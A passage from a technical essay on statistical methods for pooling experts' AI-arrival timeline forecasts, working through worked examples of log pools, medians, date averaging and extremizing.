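√(f_1(t) f_2(t)) = √0.001 × e^(−0.055t) ≈ 0.0316 e^(−0.055t)

The area under this curve is 0.0316/0.055, or 0.575. Dividing by that area gives

f(t) = 0.055 e^(−0.055t)

This forecast also has a constant arrival rate of 5.5% a year, the average of the two forecasters' rates. The table compares it with the linear pool and with log-odds averaged separately at each date.

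| End of year | Linear pool: no arrival yet | Log-odds averaged date by date | Density log pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 63.6% | 70.2% | 57.7% |
| 2050 | 43.9% | 37.8% | 26.7% |
| 2100 | 23.9% | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| 2226 | 6.8% | 0.002% | 0.002% |

Both logarithmic methods remove most of the far tail, but they give different forecasts for the next few decades. Averaging log-odds gives a lower probability of arrival by 2036 than even the linear pool. This is because B2 puts that probability at only 9.5%, and averaging log-odds gives as much weight to confidence that AI won't arrive soon as to confidence that it won't arrive late.

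The date-by-date pool also has a yearly arrival rate that neither forecaster expects. It starts at 3.2%, the geometric mean of 10% and 1%, because over a short period each forecaster's probability of arrival is nearly proportional to their rate. It rises to 4.9% by the end of 2050 and 5.8% by the end of 2100, then settles back towards 5.5%. B1 and B2 both assume a constant rate, so the acceleration comes from the pooling.

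The two methods also respond differently when time passes without AI arriving. Suppose it has not arrived by the end of 2050. The density log pool made in 2026 then implies a 6.4% chance that it will not arrive by the end of 2100 either. Polling B1 and B2 again at the end of 2050 and pooling their new forecasts the same way also gives 6.4%. When log-odds are averaged date by date, the 2026 pool implies 6.1%, but a new pool made at the end of 2050 gives 9.3%.

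The date-by-date method fails here because B1 and B2 disagree about how strongly the absence of AI in 2050 points to arrival after 2100. Assuming AI arrives by 2100, B1 gives a 9% chance that it arrives after 2050, while B2 gives 59%. Learning that AI has not arrived by 2050 therefore multiplies B1's odds of arrival after 2100 by about 11 and B2's by about 1.7. External Bayesianity covers only evidence that everyone interprets in the same way. The density log pool meets that condition because, for any exact arrival date, everyone agrees whether AI would have arrived by 2050. An analyst who averages log-odds date by date cannot appeal to Genest's theorem when updating on another year without AI.

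### Does evidence change who is credible?

Elkin and Pettigrew's horse-race objection to external Bayesianity, that new evidence can also show which forecaster deserves more weight, bears directly on log pools.

If AI has not arrived by the end of 2050, B2 will have predicted that outcome far better than B1. The equally weighted density log pool does not adjust for this, and its rate stays at 5.5% a year indefinitely. If one of the two rates is true, an analyst might want to raise B2's weight to 90%, its share of the linear pool at that date. That would lower the pooled rate to 1.93% and raise the chance of no arrival by 2100 from 6.4% to about 38%. But the new forecast would no longer match the one the analyst gets by updating the original pool. To keep the pool externally Bayesian, the analyst has to leave the weights equal regardless of which forecaster did better.

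Keeping the weights equal is easier to defend if B1 and B2 are both making noisy guesses at an intermediate rate. The density log pool also preserves their shared assumption of a constant rate, which the linear pool does not. But under either interpretation, decades without AI would make B1's rate of 10% hard to believe, so a method that never reduces B1's weight looks worse the longer AI takes to arrive.

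External Bayesianity also applies only to evidence that everyone receives. *Geometric Pooling*, by Pettigrew and Weisberg, gives an example in which two people with the same prior about a coin's bias watch separate sets of 100 tosses. One sees 70 heads and the other sees 30. The geometric pool of their opinions about the bias is what either would have believed after seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses, although together they saw 100 heads in 200. The pool gets the proportion right but uses only half of the data, and with 50 such people it would use only a fiftieth. If AI forecasters have separate evidence about a common arrival rate, a geometric pool of their opinions about that rate will be too uncertain for the same reason.

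### The additivity objection

The other major objection is that probabilities pooled by averaging log-odds may not add up. In the three-event example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, where each expert favours a different event, this method gave each event 32.5%. The pooled probability that one of the first two events happens should therefore be 65%, but pooling the experts' probabilities for "the first or the second" directly gives 67.5%.

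*A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox*, an online essay written partly in response, attributes the discrepancy to merging outcomes before pooling. If an analyst pools the experts' full distributions over the three events, the geometric means are equal, and rescaling them gives each event a probability of one third. The analyst gets 32.5% only by first merging two of the events into "not the first".

The essay gives a general reason for caution about such merging. Suppose some evidence multiplies the relative odds of outcome B by e_B and those of outcome C by e_C. The right factor for "B or C" is

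(p_B e_B + p_C e_C) / (p_B + p_C)

where p_B and p_C are a person's prior probabilities for B and C. Two people who interpret the evidence identically will still use different factors for the merged outcome if they divided their probability between B and C differently. B1 and B2 did exactly this when they merged all the dates up to 2100 into one outcome.

Pettigrew and Weisberg therefore define the geometric pool only relative to a chosen partition, a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true. This answers the charge of incoherence, but the analyst still has to choose the partition.

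For AI timelines, averaging log-odds along the cumulative curve is one coherent choice. Each forecaster's cumulative probability never falls as the dates advance, so their log-odds never fall either, and neither does a weighted average of them. Converting that average back to probabilities preserves the order, so the pooled curve never falls and stays between 0% and 100%. The analyst can then find the probability of any interval by subtraction. Pooling the interval probabilities directly can cause problems. The table pools them directly for panel A in two ways.

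| Arrival | Linear pool | Log-odds along the cumulative curve | Log-odds for each interval separately | Geometric mean over three intervals, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2050 | 67.4% | 74.1% | 74.1% | 77.9% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 9.5% | 16.5% | 8.3% | 12.0% |
| After 2100 or never | 23.1% | 9.4% | 9.4% | 10.2% |
| Total before rounding | 100% | 100% | 91.8% | 100% |

Three versions of log-odds averaging, applied to the same five forecasts, give probabilities of 8.3%, 12.0% and 16.5% for arrival between 2051 and 2100. The last is higher than any of the individual forecasts, none of which exceeded 15%. Pooling the intervals separately leaves more than 8% of the probability unaccounted for, compared with 2.5% in the three-event example. The probability of arrival after 2050 also depends on how the analyst divides the timeline. It is 25.9% when the only options are "by 2050" and "later",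 and 22.1% when the analyst splits the later period at 2100 and rescales.

Panel B is even more sensitive to the choice of intervals. With two intervals divided at 2050, the post-2050 probability is 37.8%. Dividing the later interval at 2100 lowers it to 29.5%, and as all of time is divided into ever smaller intervals, it approaches the density log pool's 26.7%. The division at 2100 matters because B1 and B2 disagree so much about what happens after 2050. If AI has not arrived by then, B1 gives a 99% chance that it comes by 2100, while B2 gives 39%. Geometric pooling gives less weight to a group of outcomes when the forecasters concentrate their probability on different members of it, but that disagreement is visible only when the group is divided.

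The density log pool avoids this arbitrary choice of intervals. A commenter on *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* showed that the pool gives the same forecast whether the forecasters describe time in years or on some other continuous scale, such as the logarithm of the waiting time. Changing the scale multiplies everyone's density at a given date by the same factor, so the geometric mean changes by that factor too. But the method requires each forecaster's density at every date. An analyst with only three survey answers per person has to fit a curve to get those densities, and the pooled tail then depends on the curves' values at dates the respondents gave no answer for.

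## Taking the median, trimming outliers and averaging dates

In a linear pool, most of the late tail can come from one forecaster who doubts that AI will arrive early. A log-odds average can lose nearly all of its late tail if one forecaster is almost certain that it will. Taking the median of the forecasters' cumulative probabilities at each date limits both effects.

In panel A the middle forecaster is A3 at both dates, so the median pool gives 20% after 2050 and 8% after 2100. The linear pool gave 32.6% and 23.1%, and averaging log-odds gave 25.9% and 9.4%.

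### What the median protects against

The median post-2050 probability stays at 20% even if A5 rises from 90% to 99.9% or 100%. It also stays at 20% if A1 drops to 0%, which would drag the geometric mean of odds to 0%. Bad curve fitting does less harm too. If a fitted gamma curve shrank A2's 10% to 0.02%, the median would still be 20%. Changing any one panel A member's forecast can't move the median below A2's 10% or above A4's 40%.

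The median's resistance to outliers also shuts out good information. If nine people say 1 in 100 million and a tenth says 1 in 10, the median is 1 in 100 million. This helps when the tenth person is wrong about a lottery ticket, but it discards the correct forecast when they are right about a virus.

On a single yes-or-no question, the median can, like log-odds averaging, give the same result whether forecasts are updated before or after they are pooled. Suppose a stall in AI progress leads all five members of panel A to multiply their odds of late arrival by 4. Their order doesn't change, so A3 remains the median forecaster, and the median rises from 20% to 50%. Updating the pooled 20% directly also gives 50%. The two results match for any odd-sized panel whose members agree on how strong the evidence is. They can differ when the evidence is another year without AI, because that may change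 the forecasters' order.

In *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (2013), Hora and colleagues proposed the median as an alternative to the linear pool. They show that the median is better calibrated than the average of the probabilities when the experts are independent and well calibrated. Taylor and Meng note that the median of calibrated forecasts is still underconfident, or too spread out, though less so than their average.

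### One curve from both directions

Averaging forecasters' probabilities at each date (a linear pool) can give a very different result from averaging their dates at each probability, so anyone who averages has to choose between the two. Taking the median gives the same result either way if the number of forecasters is odd and their cumulative probability curves are strictly increasing.

To prove this, suppose there are 2m + 1 forecasters. Let F_i(t) be forecaster i's cumulative probability at date t, let V(t) be the median of those probabilities, and let H(p) be the median of the dates at which each forecaster's cumulative probability reaches p.

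- V(t) is at least p exactly when m + 1 or more forecasters have F_i(t) ≥ p.
- Since every curve is strictly increasing, F_i(t) ≥ p exactly when forecaster i reaches p at date t or earlier.
- So V(t) is at least p exactly when m + 1 or more of the dates fall at or before t, and that is exactly when H(p) ≤ t.

This holds for every date and every probability, so V and H trace the same curve. The counting also works when some answers are "never", because an analyst can rank "never" after every date. Taylor and Meng prove that, for an odd-sized panel, taking the median along any sloping line between the vertical and the horizontal also gives the same curve.

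The proof fails for an even number of forecasters because no one is in the middle. The usual fix is to take the midpoint of the two middle values, but the midpoint of two probabilities doesn't generally correspond to the midpoint of two dates. Panel B is the extreme case because it has only two forecasters, which makes the median the same as the average. The median of the probabilities puts 43.9% after 2050, while the median of the dates puts 64.6% there. In a large panel the two middle forecasters are usually close together, so the gap is small. An analyst can avoid the gap entirely by taking the lower of the two middle probabilities, which matches the later of the two middle dates.

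Adamczewski says he used the median on the AI Impacts survey because of this convenience, and he has very little confidence that the median is better than averaging the probabilities.

### Split panels

Making the extreme forecasts more extreme doesn't change the median, but a change of mind near the middle can move it a lot. Suppose 51 forecasters put the post-2050 probability at 5% and 50 others put it at 95%. The median is 5%, but if one person moves from the first group to the second, it jumps to 95%.

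| Method | 51 at 5%, 50 at 95% | 50 at 5%, 51 at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 95% |
| Linear pool | 49.6% | 50.4% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 49.3% | 50.7% |

This method gives a near-certain forecast even though the forecasters are almost evenly split, and one person's answer could swing that forecast by 90 points. The same change in answer would move the other two methods' forecasts by about one point.

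Real panels can split in this way. Adamczewski found that respondents' probabilities for the full automation of all occupations by 2080 and by 2100 formed one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. The median then depends heavily on which cluster is slightly larger, and therefore on who answered the survey.

In general, the median has a milder version of the same effect on the late tail. Compared with the average, it thins the tail when most forecasters expect early dates and fattens it when most expect late ones. Most of Panel A expects early dates, and its median post-2050 probability of 20% is well below its average of 32.6%. Subtracting each of the panel's probabilities from 100% gives a mostly late panel, with answers of 97%, 90%, 80%, 60% and 10%, and its median of 80% is above its average of 67.4%.

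This rule of thumb depends on the minority being further from the middle than the majority. If three forecasters put the probability of late arrival at 1%, 45% and 46%, all of them think it less likely than not, yet their median of 45% is above their average of 31%.

For the same panel, the median cumulative curve can also start below the average and end above it. At an early date, most forecasters may give a low chance that AI has arrived while a few give a high one, which pulls the average above the median. At a much later date, most are nearly sure that it has arrived and a few still doubt it, which pulls the average below the median. Adamczewski saw this pattern for every milestone he plotted. So at sufficiently distant dates, the median usually gives the thinner tail, even in a panel that mostly expects AI after 2050.

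The extreme case of a late forecast is "never". If all of A5's 80% after 2100 were for "never" and the other forecasters in panel A were certain that AI would eventually arrive, the linear pool would give "never" 16% and the median pool would give it 0%. In a panel with an odd number of forecasters, the median gives "never" some probability only if more than half of the forecasters do.

The median pool follows one person's forecast until another forecaster's curve crosses it, then switches to that forecast. The pooled curve has a corner at the crossing, so the yearly arrival rate can jump there even if every forecaster expects it to change smoothly. The chance of arrival in a particular year, when read from a median curve, can therefore be misleading.

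### Trimming

An analyst can also remove the most extreme forecasts at each end and average the rest. Removing A1 and A5 from panel A leaves post-2050 probabilities of 10%, 20% and 40%. Their linear pool is 23.3%. Their odds are 1/9, 1/4 and 2/3, and the geometric mean of those odds is 0.265, which corresponds to a probability of 20.9%.

| Method | Post-2050 probability | Post-2100 probability |
|---|---|---|
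| Linear pool, all five | 32.6% | 23.1% |
| Linear pool, A1 and A5 removed | 23.3% | 11.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds, all five | 25.9% | 9.4% |
| Geometric mean of odds, A1 and A5 removed | 20.9% | 7.7% |
| Median | 20% | 8% |

Removing one forecaster from each end halves the linear pool's post-2100 probability, because A5 supplied most of it and A1 supplied almost none. Trimming changes the log-odds pool less, because A1's low probability had been offsetting much of A5's high one. Removing another forecaster from each end leaves only A3, the median. Trimming therefore ranges from the average to the median, and the analyst has to decide how many forecasters to remove.

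Trimming can also widen a pool. Taylor and Meng describe work by Jose and colleagues that compares exterior trimming, which removes the outer forecasts, with interior trimming, which removes the central ones. Interior trimming suits panels whose pooled forecast would otherwise be too narrow. Removing only A3 from panel A raises the linear pool's probability of a date after 2050 to 35.8%, and of a date after 2100 to 26.9%.

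Jose and colleagues also suggest two ways to decide which forecasts to remove. An analyst can trim the probabilities separately at each date, or rank the forecasters by their mean dates and remove whole curves. Ranking by means works badly for AI timelines because anyone who gives "never" even a 1% chance has an infinite mean date, and so ranks later than someone who is sure that AI will arrive in the year 3000. Ranking by median dates would avoid this, as long as no more than one or two forecasters think "never" is more likely than not.

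Some analysts remove forecasts by judgment instead. Curators at the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly forecasts of deaths in the United States, dropped teams whose forecasts were clearly unrealistic. They could judge this because new death counts came in every week. Nobody has comparable evidence about A5, so an analyst who removed it would mostly be deciding the size of the late tail in advance. Removing A5 alone would cut the linear pool's post-2050 probability to 18.3%.

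### Averaging dates

Date averaging is horizontal pooling with an ordinary average. If a survey has asked everyone for the years at which they would be 10%, 50% and 90% confident, the analyst can average each set of years without fitting any curves. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, gives this simplicity as a reason people use the method. But three average years don't give a post-2050 probability unless 2050 is one of them, so the analyst often has to fit a curve at the end.

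In panel B, a forecaster with yearly rate r reaches cumulative probability p after −ln(1 − p)/r years. That is 10 × −ln(1 − p) years for B1 and 100 × −ln(1 − p) for B2. The average is 55 × −ln(1 − p), which is the curve of a forecaster with an average wait of 55 years. The pooled probability that AI has not arrived after t years is therefore

S(t) = e^(−t/55)

This gives 64.6% after 2050, 26.0% after 2100 and 2.6% more than 200 years away. The pooled rate is a constant 1.8% a year.

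*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* proves that averaging dates gives the same mean as the linear pool but a lower variance. For example, both pools in Panel B have a mean wait of 55 years, but the standard deviation is 84 years for the linear pool and 55 for the date average.

Cooke's analysis shows where the result comes from. Imagine producing a random date from each pool. For the linear pool, pick a forecaster at random and then draw a date from that person's distribution. For the date average, pick a random percentile, look up every forecaster's date at that percentile, and average those dates. The two procedures have the same mean because each gives every forecaster equal weight. The second has a lower variance because it averages several dates before recording one, while the first can land on a single forecaster's most extreme date. Cooke splits the reduction into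 two steps:

variance of linear pool ≥ average of the forecasters' variances ≥ variance of date average

For panel B the three figures are 7,075, 5,050 and 3,025.

The date average has a lower variance than the linear pool but more probability after 2050, 64.6% compared with 43.9%. It also has more after 2100, and falls below the linear pool only from about 2111. Variance depends on squared distances from the mean, so the linear pool's small probability of waits of several centuries adds a lot to its variance. Those long waits also raise its mean. The date average has the same mean without them, so it has to put less probability on early arrival, with a 17% chance by the end of 2036 compared with 36% in the linear pool. The theorem compares whole distributions, so it doesn't imply that the date average has less probability after every date. 2050 is before panel B's pooled mean, and a narrower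 distribution can easily have more probability after such a date.

#### Disagreement and the choice of scale

Cooke's main worry is that the width of a date average doesn't depend on how far apart the forecasters are. If two people have bell curves with standard deviations of 5 years, one centred on 2035 and the other on 2045, the date average is centred on 2040 and also has a standard deviation of 5 years. If the second curve is centred on 2135 instead, the date average moves to 2085, but its standard deviation is still 5 years. It then puts about 95% of its probability between 2075 and 2095, a period that both forecasters practically rule out. It also puts almost 100% after 2050, while the linear pool puts about 50% there.

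This is a strong objection if one of the two people is right and nobody knows which. If both are reading the same evidence with some random error, a date in between is more sensible, although errors of fifty years in opposite directions would make their standard deviations of 5 years hard to believe. Tests on past forecasts of other quantities have had mixed results.

The answer also depends on how the analyst measures time, which is a less familiar problem. An analyst using horizontal pooling can instead average the logarithms of the waits, which amounts to taking the geometric mean of the waits. For B1 and B2, this gives an average wait of √(10 × 100) = 31.6 years instead of 55.

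| End of year | Linear pool: no arrival yet | Average of dates | Geometric mean of waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 63.6% | 83.4% | 72.9% |
| 2050 | 43.9% | 64.6% | 46.8% |
| 2100 | 23.9% | 26.0% | 9.6% |
| 2226 | 6.8% | 2.6% | 0.2% |

Averaging dates gives different results on different scales. The midpoint between 10 and 100 years is 55 years if the analyst averages years, but about 32 if the analyst averages powers of ten. Changing the scale would not affect the linear pool, the median of an odd-sized panel or the density log pool. Neither scale is obviously the natural one for AI timelines. Forecasters often seem to think in multiples when the dates are distant, since the difference between 10 and 20 years feels larger than that between 110 and 120.

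On panel B, these horizontal methods and the density log pool all produce a constant arrival rate, and they differ only in how they average 10% and 1%. The density log pool uses the ordinary average, 5.5%. Taking the geometric mean of the waits gives the geometric mean of the rates, 3.2%, and averaging dates gives the harmonic mean, 1.8%. Cooke shows more generally that when dates are averaged, the pooled density at each percentile is the harmonic mean of the forecasters' densities at that percentile. A harmonic mean stays close to the smallest number (for 0.01 and 0.99 it is about 0.02), so the forecaster with the most spread-out distribution, which in panel B is the late forecaster, B2, dominates the pool.

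#### Very late answers and "never"

Dates can be arbitrarily late, so a few enormous answers can dominate an average. Among the AI Impacts respondents who gave dates for full automation, the median answer for when it would have a 50% chance of arriving was 70 years, and the mean was about 784,000 years. Adamczewski concluded that averaging these dates would put any given probability of arrival "essentially infinitely many years away", and found that the geometric mean of the years also had problems.

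Averaging dates fails when a forecaster gives some probability to "never", because that forecaster has no dates for the highest percentiles. If A5 gives "never" 80% and the analyst treats A5's missing dates as infinitely late, the pooled curve can't rise above 20%, however early the other four forecasters' dates are. Under this treatment, the pooled probability of "never" equals the highest that anyone in the panel gives. Pooling log-odds date by date has the opposite effect, since one forecaster who rules out "never" reduces its pooled probability to zero.

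Replacing "never" with a distant date doesn't help much, because the average then depends heavily on the date chosen. In a panel of five, entering one "never" as 1,000 years contributes 200 years to the average wait, and entering it as 5,000 years contributes 1,000. Leaving out the person who answered "never" would remove the kind of doubt that the late tail is supposed to represent.

### Averaging at an angle

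Taylor and Meng propose a compromise called angular combining. The analyst draws parallel lines that slope down from left to right across the chart, so each line crosses every forecaster's curve once. For each line, the analyst averages the dates and the probabilities at the crossing points, and these averages trace out the pooled curve. Horizontal lines would give the date average and vertical lines the linear pool.

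The angular average has the same mean as the other two methods, which is the average of the forecasters' means. The median pool and the density log pool don't generally preserve that average. The angular average's variance is lower than the linear pool's, and Taylor and Meng prove that it also rises steadily as the lines get steeper if the forecasters' distributions are symmetric, have a single peak and differ only in where they are centred. A sloping line crosses a curve even where it has levelled off, so the method still works when forecasters give some probability to "never". As the dates advance, the pooled probability of "never" approaches the average of the forecasters' probabilities, as it does in a linear pool.

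For panel B, lines that fall from 100% to 0% over a century give 53.5% after 2050, between the linear pool's 43.9% and the date average's 64.6%. But they give 19.9% after 2100, below both the linear pool's 23.9% and the date average's 26.0%. B1's and B2's distributions are skewed and have different widths, so they don't meet the conditions of the steady-variance theorem. Even if they did, the theorem would not guarantee a result between the other two methods' results at every date.

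The analyst also has to choose the angle. Taylor and Meng try every whole number of degrees from 0 to 90 and keep the one that would have scored best on past forecasts. There are no past arrivals of human-level AI to score, so an analyst would have to guess. The effect of a given angle also depends on how the analyst scales the date axis. Taylor and Meng give the axis a length of one and suggest that it cover at least the range from 1% to 99% for every forecaster. B2 takes about 460 years to reach 99%. On an axis of that length, 45-degree lines put 61.4% of the probability after 2050, compared with 53.5% on a 100-year axis. A forecaster who gives "never" more than 1% has no 99% date.

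Yu and colleagues propose radial averaging, which lets the slope change along the curve by using lines that fan out from a few chosen points. An analyst can, for example, average dates in the early part of the distribution and gradually shift to averaging probabilities in the late tail, where "never" matters. Some arrangements make the pool narrower than a date average or wider than a linear pool. The extra freedom is useful when there is a record of forecasts and outcomes to tune it on, which AI timelines lack.

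### Medians do not multiply

Another way to handle "never" is to ask about it separately. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it is that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, when. The experts' median answers were 80% and 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong records on shorter-range questions, gave medians of 80% and 2047.

Multiplying the experts' median answers, 80% and 50%, gives a 40% chance by 2050. But the person with the middle answer to one question may not have the middle answer to the other, so multiplying each expert's own answers first and then taking the median may give a different result. An example with three invented forecasters shows how large the difference can be.

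| Forecaster | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 95% | 80% | 76% |
| C2 | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| C3 | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 24% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 40%, but the median of the forecasters' own products is 24%. The post-2050 probability is therefore 60% by the first calculation and 76% by the second. The error can also go the other way. If the three pairs were 95% and 50%, 80% and 60%, and 40% and 20%, the medians would again be 80% and 50%, but the median product would be 47.5%.

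The Institute's two medians do imply that the median post-2050 probability is at least about 50%. An expert's probability of agreement by 2050 can't be higher than it would be if the expert assumed that agreement comes before 2100. The median of those conditional probabilities is about 50%, because the median year is 2050 and medians over dates give the same curve as medians over probabilities. So the median probability for 2050 without that assumption is at most about 50%. The two medians set no useful upper limit on the post-2050 probability. If nearly half the experts thought AGI very unlikely before 2100, and a different near-half thought it very unlikely by 2050 even if it came before 2100, almost everyone's post-2050 probability would be close to 100%.

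The actual answers are probably much more consistent than that, since people who think AGI likely this century presumably tend to expect it earlier as well. If the experts ranked in the same order on both questions, the same person would give the median answer to each, and multiplying the medians would give exactly the right result. So 60% is a reasonable estimate, but the medians alone can't confirm it. The Institute could find the exact figure by multiplying each expert's two answers and then taking the median.

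In 2023, Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters about Joe Carlsmith's argument that power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith broke the argument into six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* reports median probabilities of 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. Their product is about 0.2%, but the superforecasters' median for the whole argument was 1%, about five times as high. Taking medians may not explain the whole gap, because some people may have given overall answers that didn't match the product of the probabilities they gave the premises, a possibility the survey asked them about.

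The product of the averages also differs from the average of the products. The average answers of C1, C2 and C3 to the two questions are 71.7% and 53.3%, which multiply to 38.2%, but their individual products average 40%. The linear pool still gives coherent probabilities if the analyst averages the products first and then calculates the conditional probability, 40/71.7 = 56%. Dividing the median product by the median first answer gives 24/80 = 30%, which is C2's answer to the second question and well below the median answer of 50%.

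Median probabilities can also fail to add up to 100%. In panel A, the medians are 80% for arrival by 2050, 10% for 2051 to 2100 and 8% for later or never, a total of 98%. Reading all three from the median cumulative curve raises the middle period to 12% and the total to 100%, but this method only works for outcomes with a natural order.

The Forecasting Research Institute reported medians for the AGI question, but averages for a question in the same survey that asked experts to divide their probability among levels of AI's impact on society by 2040. On average, they gave 35% to an impact comparable to electricity's. An earlier report on the Institute's panel, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes how it builds pooled distributions. Respondents typically give the values at which they would be 25%, 50% and 75% confident. The Institute fits a beta or gamma curve to each person's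 values and takes the weighted average of the curves, which is a linear pool.

The Institute's headline median and its pooled distribution can give different late tails from the same answers. The Institute warns that the pooled distributions may be less reliable below the 25% point and above the 75% point, where the fitted curves extrapolate. In 2026, the median expert's 75% date was 2065. For an expert who gave that date, the distribution after 2065 would come entirely from the shape of the fitted curve.

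## Extremizing the pooled forecast

Averaging probabilities, averaging log-odds and taking the median all give a result between the lowest and highest forecasts. Extremizing can take the result outside that range. The analyst pools the forecasts first, then multiplies the pooled log-odds by a factor a greater than 1. If the pooled probability is p, the extremized probability is

p^a / [p^a + (1 − p)^a]

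Panel A's average log-odds of arrival after 2050 are −1.05, a probability of 25.9%. Multiplying them by 1.5 gives −1.58, or 17.1%. The same factor lowers the post-2100 probability from 9.4% to 3.2%. It therefore removes a third of the probability after 2050 and two-thirds of the probability after 2100. Switching from the linear pool to averaged log-odds lowered the post-2050 probability by 6.7 points, and this factor lowers it by another 8.8.

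### Why a pooled forecast may be too cautious

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) argues that averaged forecasts are too moderate partly because probabilities are bounded at 0 and 1. Suppose the evidence justifies a 1% chance of late arrival, and three people judge it with random error and say 0.14%, 1% and 6.9%. The low and high errors are equal and opposite in log-odds. In percentage points, however, no answer can be more than one point too low, while the highest is about six points too high, so the average is 2.7%. The median is still 1%, as is the average of the log-odds when converted back to a probability.

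Their other reason also applies to those two methods. A forecaster who knows they are missing evidence that other people have will sensibly stay closer to 50%. This can make the forecaster better calibrated, but the group has more evidence than any one member, so a typical member's caution is excessive for the group.

For example, two forecasters start at 50% for late arrival, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that brings them down to 25%. Their odds fall from 1 to 1/3, so each piece of evidence divides the odds by 3. Someone with both pieces would divide by 9 and reach odds of 1/9, or 10%. The linear pool, the median and the average of the log-odds all give 25%. Doubling the pooled log-odds, from −1.10 to −2.20, gives the correct 10%.

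With n forecasters, the same reasoning gives a factor of n. This assumes their evidence is independent given the outcome, meaning that someone who already knew whether AI would arrive late could not use one forecaster's evidence to predict another's. Panel A would need a factor of 5, which would leave only a 0.5% probability of arrival after 2050.

Separate evidence can justify a smaller extremizing factor. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) describes a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two people each see a different toss, and both tosses land heads. Each person now gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads, while someone who had seen both tosses would give it 3/4. Moving from 2/3 to 3/4 means multiplying the log-odds by about 1.6. Both tosses are evidence about one unknown bias, much as two AI forecasters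 may have separate evidence about one unknown rate of progress.

### How large a factor

Baron and colleagues calculated which extremizing factors would have given the best Brier scores on 80 two-outcome questions about international events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. For people who rated themselves as more expert on a question, the best factor was 2.43 for the average probability and 1.78 for the median. For everyone else, it was 3.08 for the average and 2.34 for the median. This fits their explanation, since experts should feel they are missing less information, and the median needs no correction for the ends of the scale. Applied to panel A, the experts' factors would lower the probability after 2050 from 32.6% to 14.6% in the linear pool and from 20% to 7.8% in the median.

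They chose these factors already knowing the outcomes, which makes any method with an adjustable number look better than it is. They also report later cases in which the best factor was below 1, presumably because the original forecasts were too extreme. A factor of 0.69 would raise panel A's log-odds pool from 25.9% to the linear pool's 32.6%.

Satopää et al. (2014) extremize the average log-odds directly. For a set of geopolitical questions, they estimated that the best factor was between about 1.16 and 3.92. The table shows the results of applying both ends of that range, and some values in between, to panel A.

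| Factor applied to the average log-odds | Post-2050 probability | Post-2100 probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no extremizing) | 25.9% | 9.4% |
| 1.16 | 22.8% | 6.7% |
| 1.5 | 17.1% | 3.2% |
| 1.73 | 13.9% | 1.9% |
| 3.92 | 1.6% | 0.01% |

The pooled probability for the period after 2050 varies by 21 percentage points across extremizing factors from 1.16 to 3.92. Without extremizing, the linear pool, the log-odds pool and the median differ by less than 13 points. An analyst who extremizes therefore has to justify the factor at least as carefully as the pooling method.

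Neyman and Roughgarden derive an extremizing factor from theory. The analyst in their model knows the forecasters' common prior but not how much evidence they share. The pool needs no extremizing if the forecasters all saw the same evidence, but it may need a factor as large as the number of forecasters if each saw independent evidence. The factor with the best worst-case guarantee lies between these extremes, rising from 1.29 for two forecasters to 1.53 for five and approaching √3 (about 1.73) for very large panels. Panel A has five members, so its factor would be 1.53, which gives a 16.6% probability after 2050.

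Someone with all five forecasters' evidence would have a lower squared error than the prior. The extremized average is guaranteed to achieve at least 41% of that reduction, and the plain average at least 34%.

These figures assume that the forecasters update correctly from their common prior and that extra evidence has diminishing returns, as the paper defines them. The second assumption excludes evidence that is useful only in combination. For example, if two people each see a different fair coin toss and are asked whether the results differ, both will say 50%. Together they know the answer, but no pooling method could recover it from their forecasts.

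The theorem is also about quantities such as GDP growth, which analysts can average and extremize without hitting a limit. Extremizing probabilities the same way can give impossible results. For example, if the prior is 50% and the average forecast is 15%, a factor of 1.53 gives a probability below zero. Applying the factor to log-odds avoids this, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover that calculation.

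### The median date stays put

Extremizing a whole curve leaves the pooled median date unchanged, because 50% has log-odds of zero, and pulls the other dates towards it. With a factor of 1.5, the date at which the original curve reached 81% becomes the new 90% date, because the log-odds of 90% are 2.20, and dividing by 1.5 gives about 1.46, or 81%. Similarly, the old 19% date becomes the new 10% date.

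Panel B's log-odds pool has a median of 18 years away, and its middle 80% runs from 3 to 49 years away. Extremizing by a factor of 1.5 narrows that range to between 6 and 37 years. The probability of arrival after 2100 falls from 2.3% to 0.4%, but the probability of arrival after 2036 rises from 70% to 78% because 2036 is before the median.

Whether extremizing raises or lowers the post-2050 probability therefore depends on whether the pooled median falls after or before 2050. Panel A's median is before 2050, so extremizing lowers the probability. If a pool puts 73% after 2050, a factor of 1.5 raises that to 81.6%. The Forecasting Research Institute's medians, multiplied together, gave roughly 60% after 2050 and 20% after 2100. The same factor would change these to 65% and 11%, so a panel that expects AI in the second half of the century becomes more confident that it will arrive then.

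Extremizing can also widen the gap between pooling methods. For Panel B, averaging log-odds gives a post-2050 probability of 37.8%, and averaging dates gives 64.6%. Extremizing by a factor of 1.5 moves these to 32.1% and 71.2%, so the gap grows from 27 to 39 percentage points.

The same rule applies to the probability of "never". At a factor of 1.5, a pooled probability of 20% falls to 11%, while one above 50% rises. The formula makes this adjustment even though the forecasters may have no separate evidence about whether AI is possible at all.

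### Pushing away from a prior

Doubling the log-odds worked for the two forecasters at 25% because both had started at 50%. Suppose they had started at 10% instead, and each had found independent evidence that raised their probability of late arrival to 25%. Their odds rose from 1/9 to 1/3, so each piece of evidence tripled the odds. Someone with both pieces would reach even odds, or 50%. Doubling the pooled log-odds still gives 10%, the probability they started with.

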